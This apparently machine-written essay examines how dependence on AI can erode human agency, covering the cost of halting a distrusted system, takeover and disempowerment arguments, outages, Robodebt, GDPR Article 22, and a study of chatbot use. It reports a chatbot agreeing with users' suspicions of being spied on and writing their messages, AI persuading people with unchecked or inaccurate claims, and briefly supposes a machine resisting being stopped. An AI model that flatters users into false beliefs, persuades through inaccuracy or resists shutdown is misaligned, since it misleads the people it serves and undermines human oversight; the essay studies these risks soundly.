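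In the economic model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms sometimes replace people with machines gradually. But if some firms are entirely human and others entirely machine, the human firms can all disappear at once when production by AI becomes cheaper. This result is theoretical, but it matters for withdrawing AI because customers of a halted machine can turn to human-run firms only while those firms still exist.

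Skilled staff may disappear even before the machine is good enough to replace them. If people expect a machine to take over a task, firms stop training for it and students stop studying it, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes how this can look like efficiency, because an organisation sees the saved wages straight away but does not notice the "capability debt" that builds up as it loses people who knew how to keep its systems running. Cutting junior posts adds to the debt, because the juniors would have become the next experts.

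### When a halt is worth its cost

Suppose there is a probability *p* that a machine is about to cause harm of size *L*, and stopping it would cause a loss of size *C*. Stopping it is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*.

To continue the invented example, the insurer's engineers find a 2% chance that a fault will cause a loss of 500 million, which is an expected loss of 10 million. While the staff can still settle claims by hand, halting the machine to repair it costs 3 million. That is less than the expected loss, so the insurer should halt it. Once the staff can no longer settle claims by hand, the same halt costs 40 million, and by this rule the insurer should keep the machine running even though it has good reason to distrust it.

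The lowest probability of harm that justifies a halt is *C*/*L*, which has risen from 0.6% to 8%. Warnings of rare disasters seldom indicate a probability that high. When the risk is 2%, nothing would have gone wrong in 49 out of 50 cases, so an executive who halts the machine will usually seem to have wasted the money. Fifty halts at that risk prevent, on average, one loss of 500 million. They used to cost 150 million in total, at 3 million each, and now cost 2 billion, at 40 million each.

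The calculation also depends on who bears the loss. If only 100 million would fall on the insurer and the rest on its customers, the insurer's expected loss is 2 million, and it would keep the machine running even if it still had a full staff. Estimating *p* is also hard when the machine is better at the work than anyone who might examine it. Stopping the machine costs even more if it resists.

If the rule includes only one year's risk, it can make an institution look more trapped than it is. If the 2% chance recurs every year, a permanent repair pays for itself after about four years, even at 40 million. The insurer could also rebuild its staff before halting, if it can tolerate the risk in the meantime.

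### Butler, Forster and Joy

In an 1863 letter to The Press, Samuel Butler proposed that people destroy every machine at once. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he wrote, the objection proved that human servitude to machines had already begun. He also expected machines to treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because machines would need people to feed, repair and build them. By this reasoning, machines would have less reason to be kind if they needed people less, and Butler allowed that they might one day reproduce without human help.

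In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of an imaginary country destroy all their machines except those of types more than 271 years old. The civil war over the decision is said to have halved the population. The treatise that persuades them admits that people who lost every tool, and all knowledge of how to make tools, would die out within six weeks. A rival Erewhonian writer replies that machines are extra limbs, in which case depending on them is no more sinister than depending on one's legs.

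E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) imagines a society losing its fallback. People live in underground cells, and a worldwide Machine supplies everything they need. The authorities abolish the respirators people need to visit the surface, and hardly anyone objects, because advanced thinkers see no reason to go there. People get better at their own duties but understand less of their neighbours', until nobody understands the Machine as a whole. When the music and the food deteriorate, people complain to a committee that only forwards complaints, then get used to the defects. When the beds fail to appear, the committee for the Mending Apparatus admits that the apparatus itself needs mending. People talk of teaching the inhabitants of Sumatra to work the central power station, which is in France. In the final panic, some scream for respirators. One cell door still opens, because its simple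 hinge doesn't depend on the power station.

The argument does not depend on a collapse nearly as complete as Forster's. But he saw that people give up a fallback while everything works and keeping it seems pointless.

Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the best-known modern version of this argument. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quotes it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and learned who wrote it only when he turned the page. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy calls the bombings murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

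Kaczynski thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide." He did not suppose that people would hand over power deliberately or that machines would seize it.

The argument should be judged on its merits even though a murderer wrote it, but it treats "the machines" as a single thing that people must either keep or switch off. A regulator can shut down one insurer's claims system without shutting down the power stations. The conclusion follows only if the systems are so entangled that nobody can stop using one without losing the others, or if nobody has kept another way of doing the work. Joy himself worried more that robots and engineered organisms might copy themselves out of control.

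### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from single institutions to the economy, culture and the state. All three serve people tolerably well today, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without people. This need is easy to overlook, since nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

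About 60% of American national income goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Because firms need workers, people have wages to spend, and firms make what those people want. If machines do the work, money no longer flows mainly to workers, and firms serve whoever has it instead. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but have little say in what the economy produces. In the severe outcome, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy is rich. Rising pay would not prove that workers are safe, because in the paper's simplified model wages grow during early automation and collapse before it is complete.

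States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives these people some leverage. Police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a government that ruins its workers loses tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on the profits of AI to a rentier state, which lives largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and so has less need to listen to its citizens. Automating the police would also remove the chance that officers refuse an order.

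The argument about culture is more speculative. Beliefs and customs that ruin the people who hold them have tended to die out with those people. If machines write, select and pass on most of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading without healthy people to spread it. The paper's early example is "Sydney", an erratic personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about it entered the training data of later models, and other companies' systems took on the same manner with a little prompting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this did little harm.

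Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state protected people from the economy, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. This could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, because competition could keep pushing owners to ask for things that left other people with less influence.

The comparison with oil states supports the theory only up to a point. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy, though it had been one long before it found the oil. Pensioners are a harder case for the theory, because they do little paid work, yet governments court them for their votes. A defender of the theory could answer that these governments still need the labour of younger adults, so the example doesn't show that votes alone would be enough. Observation can't settle this, since no state has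 yet stopped needing its people.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenario leaves out how people would react. In it, all feedback reinforces the decline, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people who expect to lose their jobs and influence organise, and may do so before the technology arrives. Similarly, customers who believe that their bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, whether or not it was sound. Jedlička therefore expects conflict, reversals and sudden breaks instead of a smooth decline. He borrows a comparison from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which technology opens a door and people still decide whether to walk through it.

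This is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is the natural result of current trends. It answers the problem of competition less well, because a firm or country that refuses the machines alone may put itself at a serious disadvantage. Opposition also has to come while institutions can still withdraw without severe harm. The Erewhonians did resist, and by Butler's account they lost half their population as a result.

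*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, questions whether handing over decisions to machines is bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a machine that reliably pursued what they want might serve them better than they do, so refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. The essay also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge. The danger of a coup or a sudden takeover by AI may become obvious only when it is too late, but a gradual process gives more warning.

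More warning helps only those who can act on it. The invented insurer knew about its fault and still could not afford to stop. In an online discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors argues that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might not solve problems that require many parties to cooperate. In an arms race between neighbouring communities, AI diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might invent more elaborate threats and commitments that make a settlement harder. The author is not certain, and thinks the answer depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* itself, the writer of another reply concedes that the paper did not explain well how a slow loss of influence relates to a sudden takeover, and suspects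 that the slow loss makes a takeover more likely.

Sienicki and Sienicki draw a sensible line between delegation and permanent disempowerment. Delegation alone does not disempower people, because they may still have real decision rights, alternatives to the machine, and institutions able to change the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent when there is no realistic way to restore their influence. For a single institution, at least, one can check whether an alternative exists.

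### What happened when systems failed

Accidental outages test whether institutions can still work without their machines. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but many machines could not restart properly, and technicians had to repair them one at a time.

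Institutions that had kept an older method could carry on, though more slowly. Airline staff in India wrote boarding passes by hand, and English family doctors used paper records and handwritten prescriptions. Some hospitals postponed non-urgent operations so that they could continue emergency care. Most American airlines recovered within a few days. Delta took longer and cancelled about 7,000 flights, partly because the software that assigns crews to flights could not catch up with the disruption. Airline staff cannot easily work out by hand where thousands of pilots and cabin crew should go next. This fits the critics' argument well, because the crew software, which makes decisions, is harder to replace than the system that prints boarding passes, which does not.

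On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud computing business in Northern Virginia disrupted banks, messaging apps and government websites for much of the day. An automated system that maintains internet addresses had left one blank and could not correct the error, so engineers had to step in, as Bainbridge would have predicted. Some owners of internet-connected mattresses made by Eight Sleep found them stuck at the wrong temperature or in the wrong position, a small parallel to the beds in Forster's story. The company could have built a way to control the beds without the cloud from the start, but it added one only after the outage.

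Four weeks later, an outage at Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, disrupted services including ChatGPT and the social network X. Website owners were free to leave Cloudflare at any time, but some who wanted to route their traffic around it during the outage first had to log in to Cloudflare, and the login page relied on a part of the system that had failed. Many of them could not switch for several hours.

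Outages of AI services have so far been easier to cope with. When ChatGPT failed for much of 10 June 2025, people could wait, switch to a competitor's chatbot or write their own emails. Their dependence was weak because the work was mostly separate pieces of text that a person could still produce. A company whose AI agents handle its orders and accounts would find it harder to switch suppliers as quickly.

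These outages lasted hours or days, and everyone knew that the systems would come back. They therefore show how much disruption a short halt causes, which is probably much less than giving up a system for good would cause. They also affected many institutions at once because those institutions shared a supplier, and a second hospital is little help as a fallback if it runs the same software.

### The comparison with electricity

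People depend on electricity, but few think it has taken away their power to govern themselves. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, trains stopped and card payments failed, but hospitals switched to generators and electricity was back within about a day. If dependence this deep is tolerable, critics need to explain why depending on a decision-making machine would be worse.

The switch-off rule is part of the explanation. Cutting off a city's electricity would do enormous harm, and *p*, the chance that the supply itself is about to cause a disaster, is normally tiny, so hardly anyone has a reason to do it. A machine that makes decisions may make them badly, which gives somebody a reason to switch it off. Its failures are also harder to notice than a blackout, because a machine that wrongly refuses one claim in 50 keeps running and appears to work normally. And its judgement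 is harder to replace than grid electricity, which a diesel generator can supply. The substitute is another source of judgement, which takes years to train or may share the machine's faults.

Coal is a closer parallel than electricity in general. Countries built their industries on coal-fired power, learned that it was doing serious harm, and could not simply stop using it. Dependence on something harmful need not be permanent, and Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in September 2024. But it first spent decades replacing coal with gas, wind and other sources, and the harm continued in the meantime.

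### Keeping withdrawal possible

The simplest way to keep withdrawal possible is to keep *C* low. In the invented example, an insurer with capable staff responds to the 2% warning by halting the machine, at a cost of 3 million. Without them, it keeps the machine running and bears an expected loss of 10 million, so the staff save it an expected 7 million per warning. They also reduce the cost of an outage, when the machine stops by itself, from 40 million to 3 million. With one warning a year and one outage every ten years, the insurer would benefit from any fallback that costs less than 10.7 million a year. If the staff cost 30 million a year, these savings would not justify keeping all of them.

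The insurer may not need enough staff to settle every claim during a halt. Suppose that four-fifths of the harm comes from a few urgent claims, such as those of people with nowhere to live. A team that could settle only those would cut the cost of halting from 40 million to 8 million, below the expected loss of 10 million, and the insurer could once again afford to halt the system. Similarly, English doctors wrote prescriptions by hand for what patients could not wait for, though this did not replace the computer system.

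People can operate a fallback only if they practise it. The United States Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation, finding a ship's position from the stars, in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. Netflix has a program that switches off its own servers at random during working hours, so that engineers can see whether the rest of the system still works. An insurer could do something similar by settling one region's claims by hand for a day every few months. The drill would keep staff in practice and give the insurer a measured value for *C* instead of a guess. It would also reveal connections that nobody had written down, such as when staff must log in to switch a system off but the login page depends on that same system.

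Some fallbacks are partly technical. Suppliers can release an update to a few machines before sending it to all of them, as CrowdStrike promised to do more widely after its failure. Customers can keep copies of their records that they can read without the supplier. Buying a second AI system from another company protects against an outage, though less reliably against bad decisions. In the Go experiments, even a program with a different kind of neural network had the same blind spot.

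A firm that pays for all this alone has higher costs than its rivals, and that cost pressure is how the problem began. Rules that bind every competitor remove the disadvantage. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must test their systems and have plans for leaving the technology suppliers they rely on for critical work. Writing a plan costs less than keeping a trained team, so a supervisor would need to watch the firm practise the plan as well as read it.

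Kulveit and colleagues propose stronger measures, including limits on what machines may decide alone and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human work in key sectors, but they regard these as stopgaps. The more a rule costs firms, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that keeps people in charge may fall behind countries that do not. They also recommend measuring the loss of human influence as it happens, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. That share would show how much people have delegated, but not whether they could take the work back. Testing that would require switching a machine off for a day and counting the claims that people managed to settle.

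## What people lose when machines decide for them

Suppose a council lets a program allocate its flats, and the program leaves fewer flats empty and houses families in urgent need sooner than the officials did. A woman who is 400th on the waiting list may still object, even if that is the right place for her. She may want to know the reasons, which would tell her what could change her position. She may also want to contest a mistake in her file, or to have some part in making the rules she lives under. A good outcome guarantees none of these. A lottery, for example, can share out flats fairly without giving anyone a reason. A program that allocates flats better than officials will give people better explanations, appeals or influence over the rules only if somebody designs it to.

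### Weizenbaum's limit

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s, was troubled that people thought such a simple program was intelligent. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he accepted that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions but argued that "they ought not be given such tasks" (quoted in Berry, *Judging Computation*, 2024). He thought even a correct decision would rest on grounds that no human being should be willing to accept. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *What computers shouldn't do*, lists battlefield planning among his examples of tasks computers shouldn't be given. It also stresses his point that large AI programs are incomprehensible. For example, someone may know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move against Kasparov.

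Weizenbaum gives two arguments in the passage. The first is that nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, so people should not give them tasks that demand wisdom. That argument would no longer hold if somebody built a wise machine. The second, his remark about unacceptable grounds, would still apply however good the machine was. On that view, a judge who sends a man to prison must have grounds that a person could hold, and a calculation does not meet that requirement just because it is usually right.

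Weizenbaum is less convincing about how to tell which tasks machines should not be given. Downes, commenting on one of his articles, finds the argument weak here because one of its tests is whether an idea would disgust every civilised person. Disgust is an unreliable guide, since organ transplants once disgusted many people.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) give a more practical reason for caution. Automated decisions often rely only on what can be counted, and this changes the decision itself. A parole board that asks whether a prisoner has changed may listen to him and to the people who know him. A program trained on records instead estimates how often people with similar records were arrested again. That estimate could be more accurate than any board's and still not show whether this prisoner has changed.

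### Rule by algorithms that people cannot follow

The philosopher John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) makes the political version of the case. It uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do within it. Such a system can arise without machines seizing power, and officials may still sign every decision. Danaher concentrates on the objection that nobody can follow the reasoning of these systems, and sets aside the familiar privacy objection that they collect data secretly.

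Danaher argues that public decisions that coerce people are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both, so he thinks it threatens legitimacy even when the results are good. He adapts this argument from the philosopher David Estlund's worry about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best.

Danaher gives the example of Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products sit side by side. This wastes less space and stock. Workers understand the purpose, but they cannot find anything unless the algorithm plots a route for them. Danaher fears that a series of sensible improvements could make people similarly dependent on algorithms in tax enforcement or criminal justice.

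Danaher argues that citizens don't need to understand every detail of a decision, but that they must be able to examine the factors behind it, because a state that coerces them without this fails to treat them as equals. Few taxpayers have read the tax code, and hardly anyone can reproduce a central bank's forecasts, which might suggest that a rough understanding is enough. But a confused taxpayer can hire an accountant, and a patient who doesn't understand her prescription can ask another doctor, whereas nobody can explain a system that is opaque to everyone. *The bittersweet desire for intelligence*, a newspaper column by Kim, imagines a superintelligence whose conclusions people receive much as a dog receives a vet's prescription.

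Danaher does not want these systems removed. They can find tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss, and they might treat minorities more fairly than officials with unconscious biases, although programmers can build the same biases into them. He doubts that human review or any other single remedy would restore what people lose. In the abstract of a later chapter, reprinted in (Roughly) Daily (2020), he describes government by algorithm as potentially "both emancipatory and enslaving".

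### A good decision or a human one

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) argues that the state does not owe people a human decision as such. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines the possible grounds for such a right. Accuracy does not support one, he says, because machines often make fewer errors than people on tasks that both can do. The opacity of machines does not either, because other people's minds are also hard to see into, and judges cannot fully explain how they reach their conclusions. He also considers people's interest in taking part and giving their side, the demand that the state treat each case individually, and effects on society at large, and concludes that none of these grounds supports a general right. He instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning a decision by a system that meets standards of due process, privacy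 and equality as well as accuracy.

Insisting on human judgement can do harm. Flint, Michigan, had a program that was highly effective at finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to relying on human judgement and found far fewer defective pipes.

Appeals to a person can also make things worse. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq imagines wealthy parents appealing against low grades that their children deserved. If reviewers grant too many of these appeals, they add more errors than they correct, like the radiologist who reversed too many of the program's correct readings. Huq would rather have reviewers examine how the program performs overall. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay about his article, agrees with him and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions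 may fade.

Huq is closer to Weizenbaum than a reader might expect from his title. He would not let machines make ethical or morally charged judgements, or decide questions where there is nothing measurable to predict, such as how well an employee performs in a job with no good measure of performance. They disagree mainly about predictions, such as whether a defendant on bail will return to court.

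A case Huq himself cites shows why overall performance is not enough. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she was refused federal housing assistance until one conscientious official looked into it. However accurate the program was on average, she needed someone with the time and authority to open her file.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

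Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared this with the income the person had reported. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her yearly income is A$26,000, so the scheme calculates that she earned A$1,000 every fortnight and demands repayment of benefits she was entitled to.

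Officials had previously treated such a mismatch as a reason to investigate, for instance by asking employers for pay records. Robodebt dropped this step and left people to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips that were years old. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

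The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring model to help choose which applications officials should check, and the model raised the scores of applicants without Dutch nationality. Officials received the scores without an explanation. The authority read the law as all-or-nothing, so parents who had missed a signature or a small contribution could owe a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000. A parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month.

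Neither system was cleverer than the officials who worked with it. Robodebt's calculation was a simple division by 26, and an experienced official would have known not to trust the result. Langford notes in *Taming the Digital Leviathan* that enthusiasts hope automation will make public decisions more predictable and efficient. Robodebt was both, but it did great damage because the state treated its output as a debt unless the person could prove otherwise, and because it could send out the same mistake every week.

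Appeals did little to stop either scheme. From 2017, members of the Australian tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge these rulings, though a challenge might have produced a binding judgment, and the tribunal did not publish them, so the scheme continued for more than two years. The highest Dutch administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. People wrote that rule and judges approved it, so much of the Dutch harm could have happened without any algorithm.

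These cases are therefore poor evidence about machines that outperform people, but a better machine could make a mistaken decision harder to contest. Suppose everyone a program bills wrongly complains, as does one in ten of those it bills correctly. If 60% of its bills are correct, 87% of complaints are justified. If 99% are correct, only 9% of complaints are justified. The more accurate program has far fewer victims, but an official who hears from one of them has good reason to expect the complaint to be unfounded.

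Both Huq's remedy and Danaher's would have helped in Australia. An audit of a few hundred files would have exposed the averaging, and a letter clearly explaining how the government had calculated the figure might have done so too.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

European law has a version of the right that Huq rejects. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand that a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

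The word "solely" lets a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the program recommends. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* notes that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of the human review. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes a similar complaint about governments worldwide, which have made human oversight central to their rules on algorithms. The experiments on people who accept wrong answers suggest that an employee's approval may add very little.

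The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in December 2023. A German lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would owe the woman nothing under Article 22, and the lender would have to explain a score it had not calculated.

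After this ruling, judges have to ask how much a decision depended on the score, even when a person made the final decision. Further cases will have to establish how much dependence counts as "strongly." In 2025 the same court ruled on the case of a woman in Austria whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of her credit assessment. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data had been used, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. Danaher asks for roughly this level of detail, which is more than the system's general purpose but less than its full workings.

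Article 22 does not guarantee that the human decision will be better than the machine's. In the Netherlands, officials did check the applications that the model had selected.

### Asking a chatbot what to do

People also hand decisions to machines when no authority makes them do so. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Under this definition of disempowerment, people who lose a skill have not necessarily lost power, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still use GPS to go where she wants.

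Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations at that rate. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

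In some of these conversations, users asked what to text a romantic partner, apparently sent Claude's wording unchanged, and came back for the next message. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others told Claude they suspected people were spying on them, and Claude agreed. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had taken an action that did not reflect their values appeared in 0.018%. The true figures are probably higher, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot.

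In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values, which they often said they regretted. They were above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, which makes sense because people who have been misled don't know it. A developer that trained a chatbot to earn good ratings could therefore make the problem worse. However, when Sharma and colleagues selected answers using a model that predicts which ones people prefer, of the kind developers use in training, the rate of disempowering answers changed little.

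Anthropic was studying its own product, and two of the four authors worked there. Claude models sorted the conversations, and outsiders cannot check the private data. The results are unflattering to the company, which is somewhat reassuring, but the rates depend on where the researchers drew the line between mild, moderate and severe. They report that Claude's rating was within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale because it counts "mild" as agreeing with "moderate".

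The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it cannot distinguish someone who asked for help with one difficult message from someone who asks about everything. It does not compare Claude with alternatives such as friends, who also tell people what they want to hear.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) predict in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* that heavy users will eventually experience their dependence as a preference and no longer want their independence back. They acknowledge that Plato's Socrates had similar fears about writing, and that those fears proved exaggerated. But they argue that AI is different because it can replace judgement itself, companies often design it to keep people using it, and it can learn its users' habits. The paper offers a theory but no new data. Its point about commercial design seems the best supported, since users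 in Sharma and colleagues' study rated the risky conversations favourably.

### Out-arguing the experts

Even when a person makes the final decision, a machine can be the main influence on it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something neutral.

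AI moved people's views 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, 5.6 points further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves, had been paid to research them, and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching from the same AI did not significantly improve their results.

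The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the coached debaters matched it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell the difference, as the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt that their partner had made things up.

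People who change their minds after hearing new facts are using their judgement normally, and an AI that argued accurately could leave them better informed. These results are worrying for agency because people were swayed by the number of claims, which they had no time to check, and whoever runs the system chooses which side it argues.

In the last experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by less than 7 pence. Four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision. The effects on opinion also faded. Among people questioned again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. An effect that fades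 over months could still matter if the conversation happens the week before an election. But the participants had volunteered for paid studies and were talking to strangers by text, typically for about 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long.

### Lee Sedol and the loss of achievement

Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in November 2019, three and a half years after losing to AlphaGo. He told South Korea's Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean players' association, so AlphaGo may not have been his only reason. But in 2024 he told the *New York Times* that he could no longer enjoy the game. He was still free to play and make his own decisions, but he had lost his sense of purpose in being so good at Go.

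Chess suggests that most people do not react this way. More than 25 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the website Chess.com had over 100 million registered accounts, though many are surely inactive. Spectators follow Magnus Carlsen, the leading player of his generation, even though a program on their phones could beat him. People also run marathons, although cars are faster. Contests between people remain interesting as long as the rules exclude machines.

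This is a good answer for anyone who plays to beat other people or to enjoy the game, but a weaker one for someone who wanted to find moves that no person or program had found before. Some players have adapted by studying with the programs, which has improved professional Go, but they are now learning from the programs what Lee had hoped to discover for himself.

Most work also lacks the protection that chess has. A tournament can ban computers because its purpose is to find the best human player, but a hospital reads scans to find cancer. If it kept a better program from reading them so that radiologists could keep taking pride in their skill, patients would be harmed.

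## Whether anyone is morally responsible for a machine's choice

If a hospital uses a program that reads scans better than its doctors do, some patients will still die because of the program's mistakes. A family may accept compensation and still ask who did wrong, and the answer may be that nobody did. Since 2004, philosophers have argued about whether machines that decide for themselves create such responsibility gaps.

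### Matthias's argument

The phrase comes from Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The maker specifies what a device will do, usually in a manual, and a user who follows the manual knows what to expect and takes over control. If a man burns his house down with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Matthias thinks that learning machines upset this arrangement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

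1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules of behaviour in response to its surroundings.
3. Its makers and users therefore cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. So, for some of the harm it does, no person is responsible.

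One of his examples is an imagined advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog. It learns that galloping saves its battery, gallops around the apartment and injures a small child. Nobody programmed it to gallop, and the parents had no particular reason to expect it.

Another example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a pathologist. Its designers made it err towards false alarms because missing a cancer is worse. Matthias considers this design right, although it will give some healthy people a frightening diagnosis. The clinic needs the program because it has no expert, so it can't have an expert check each result. Matthias thinks supervision also fails when a machine works too fast for people or has information that they lack.

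Many current AI systems stop learning before their release, but the argument still applies to them because their makers cannot fully predict what training has taught them. The premise about foresight is weaker, because people can be responsible for harm they foresaw only as a risk. Matthias admits that a maker may know how often a machine goes wrong, and replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so does not settle who is responsible. But a man who drives past a school at twice the speed limit is responsible if he hits a child, even though he didn't know that he would.

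### Sparrow's killer robots

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war, where he thinks a gap in responsibility would be intolerable. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes a hypothetical case in which an uncrewed aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned and may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried for the aircraft's attack.

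He considers the programmers first. If they warned the army that the aircraft might choose the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. The more the aircraft decides from its own experience, the less its decisions reflect the programmers' work. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies usually prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for the weapons of his day. But he argues that when a weapon really chooses its own targets, the problem goes beyond inaccuracy, and at some point the officer would be punished for a choice she did not control.

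That leaves the machine. Sparrow holds that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer. The suffering would have to be real enough that people would feel they had wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier, which defeats the purpose of building it. (In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) proposed five criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense, which avoids the question of suffering but also leaves the moral question where it was.)

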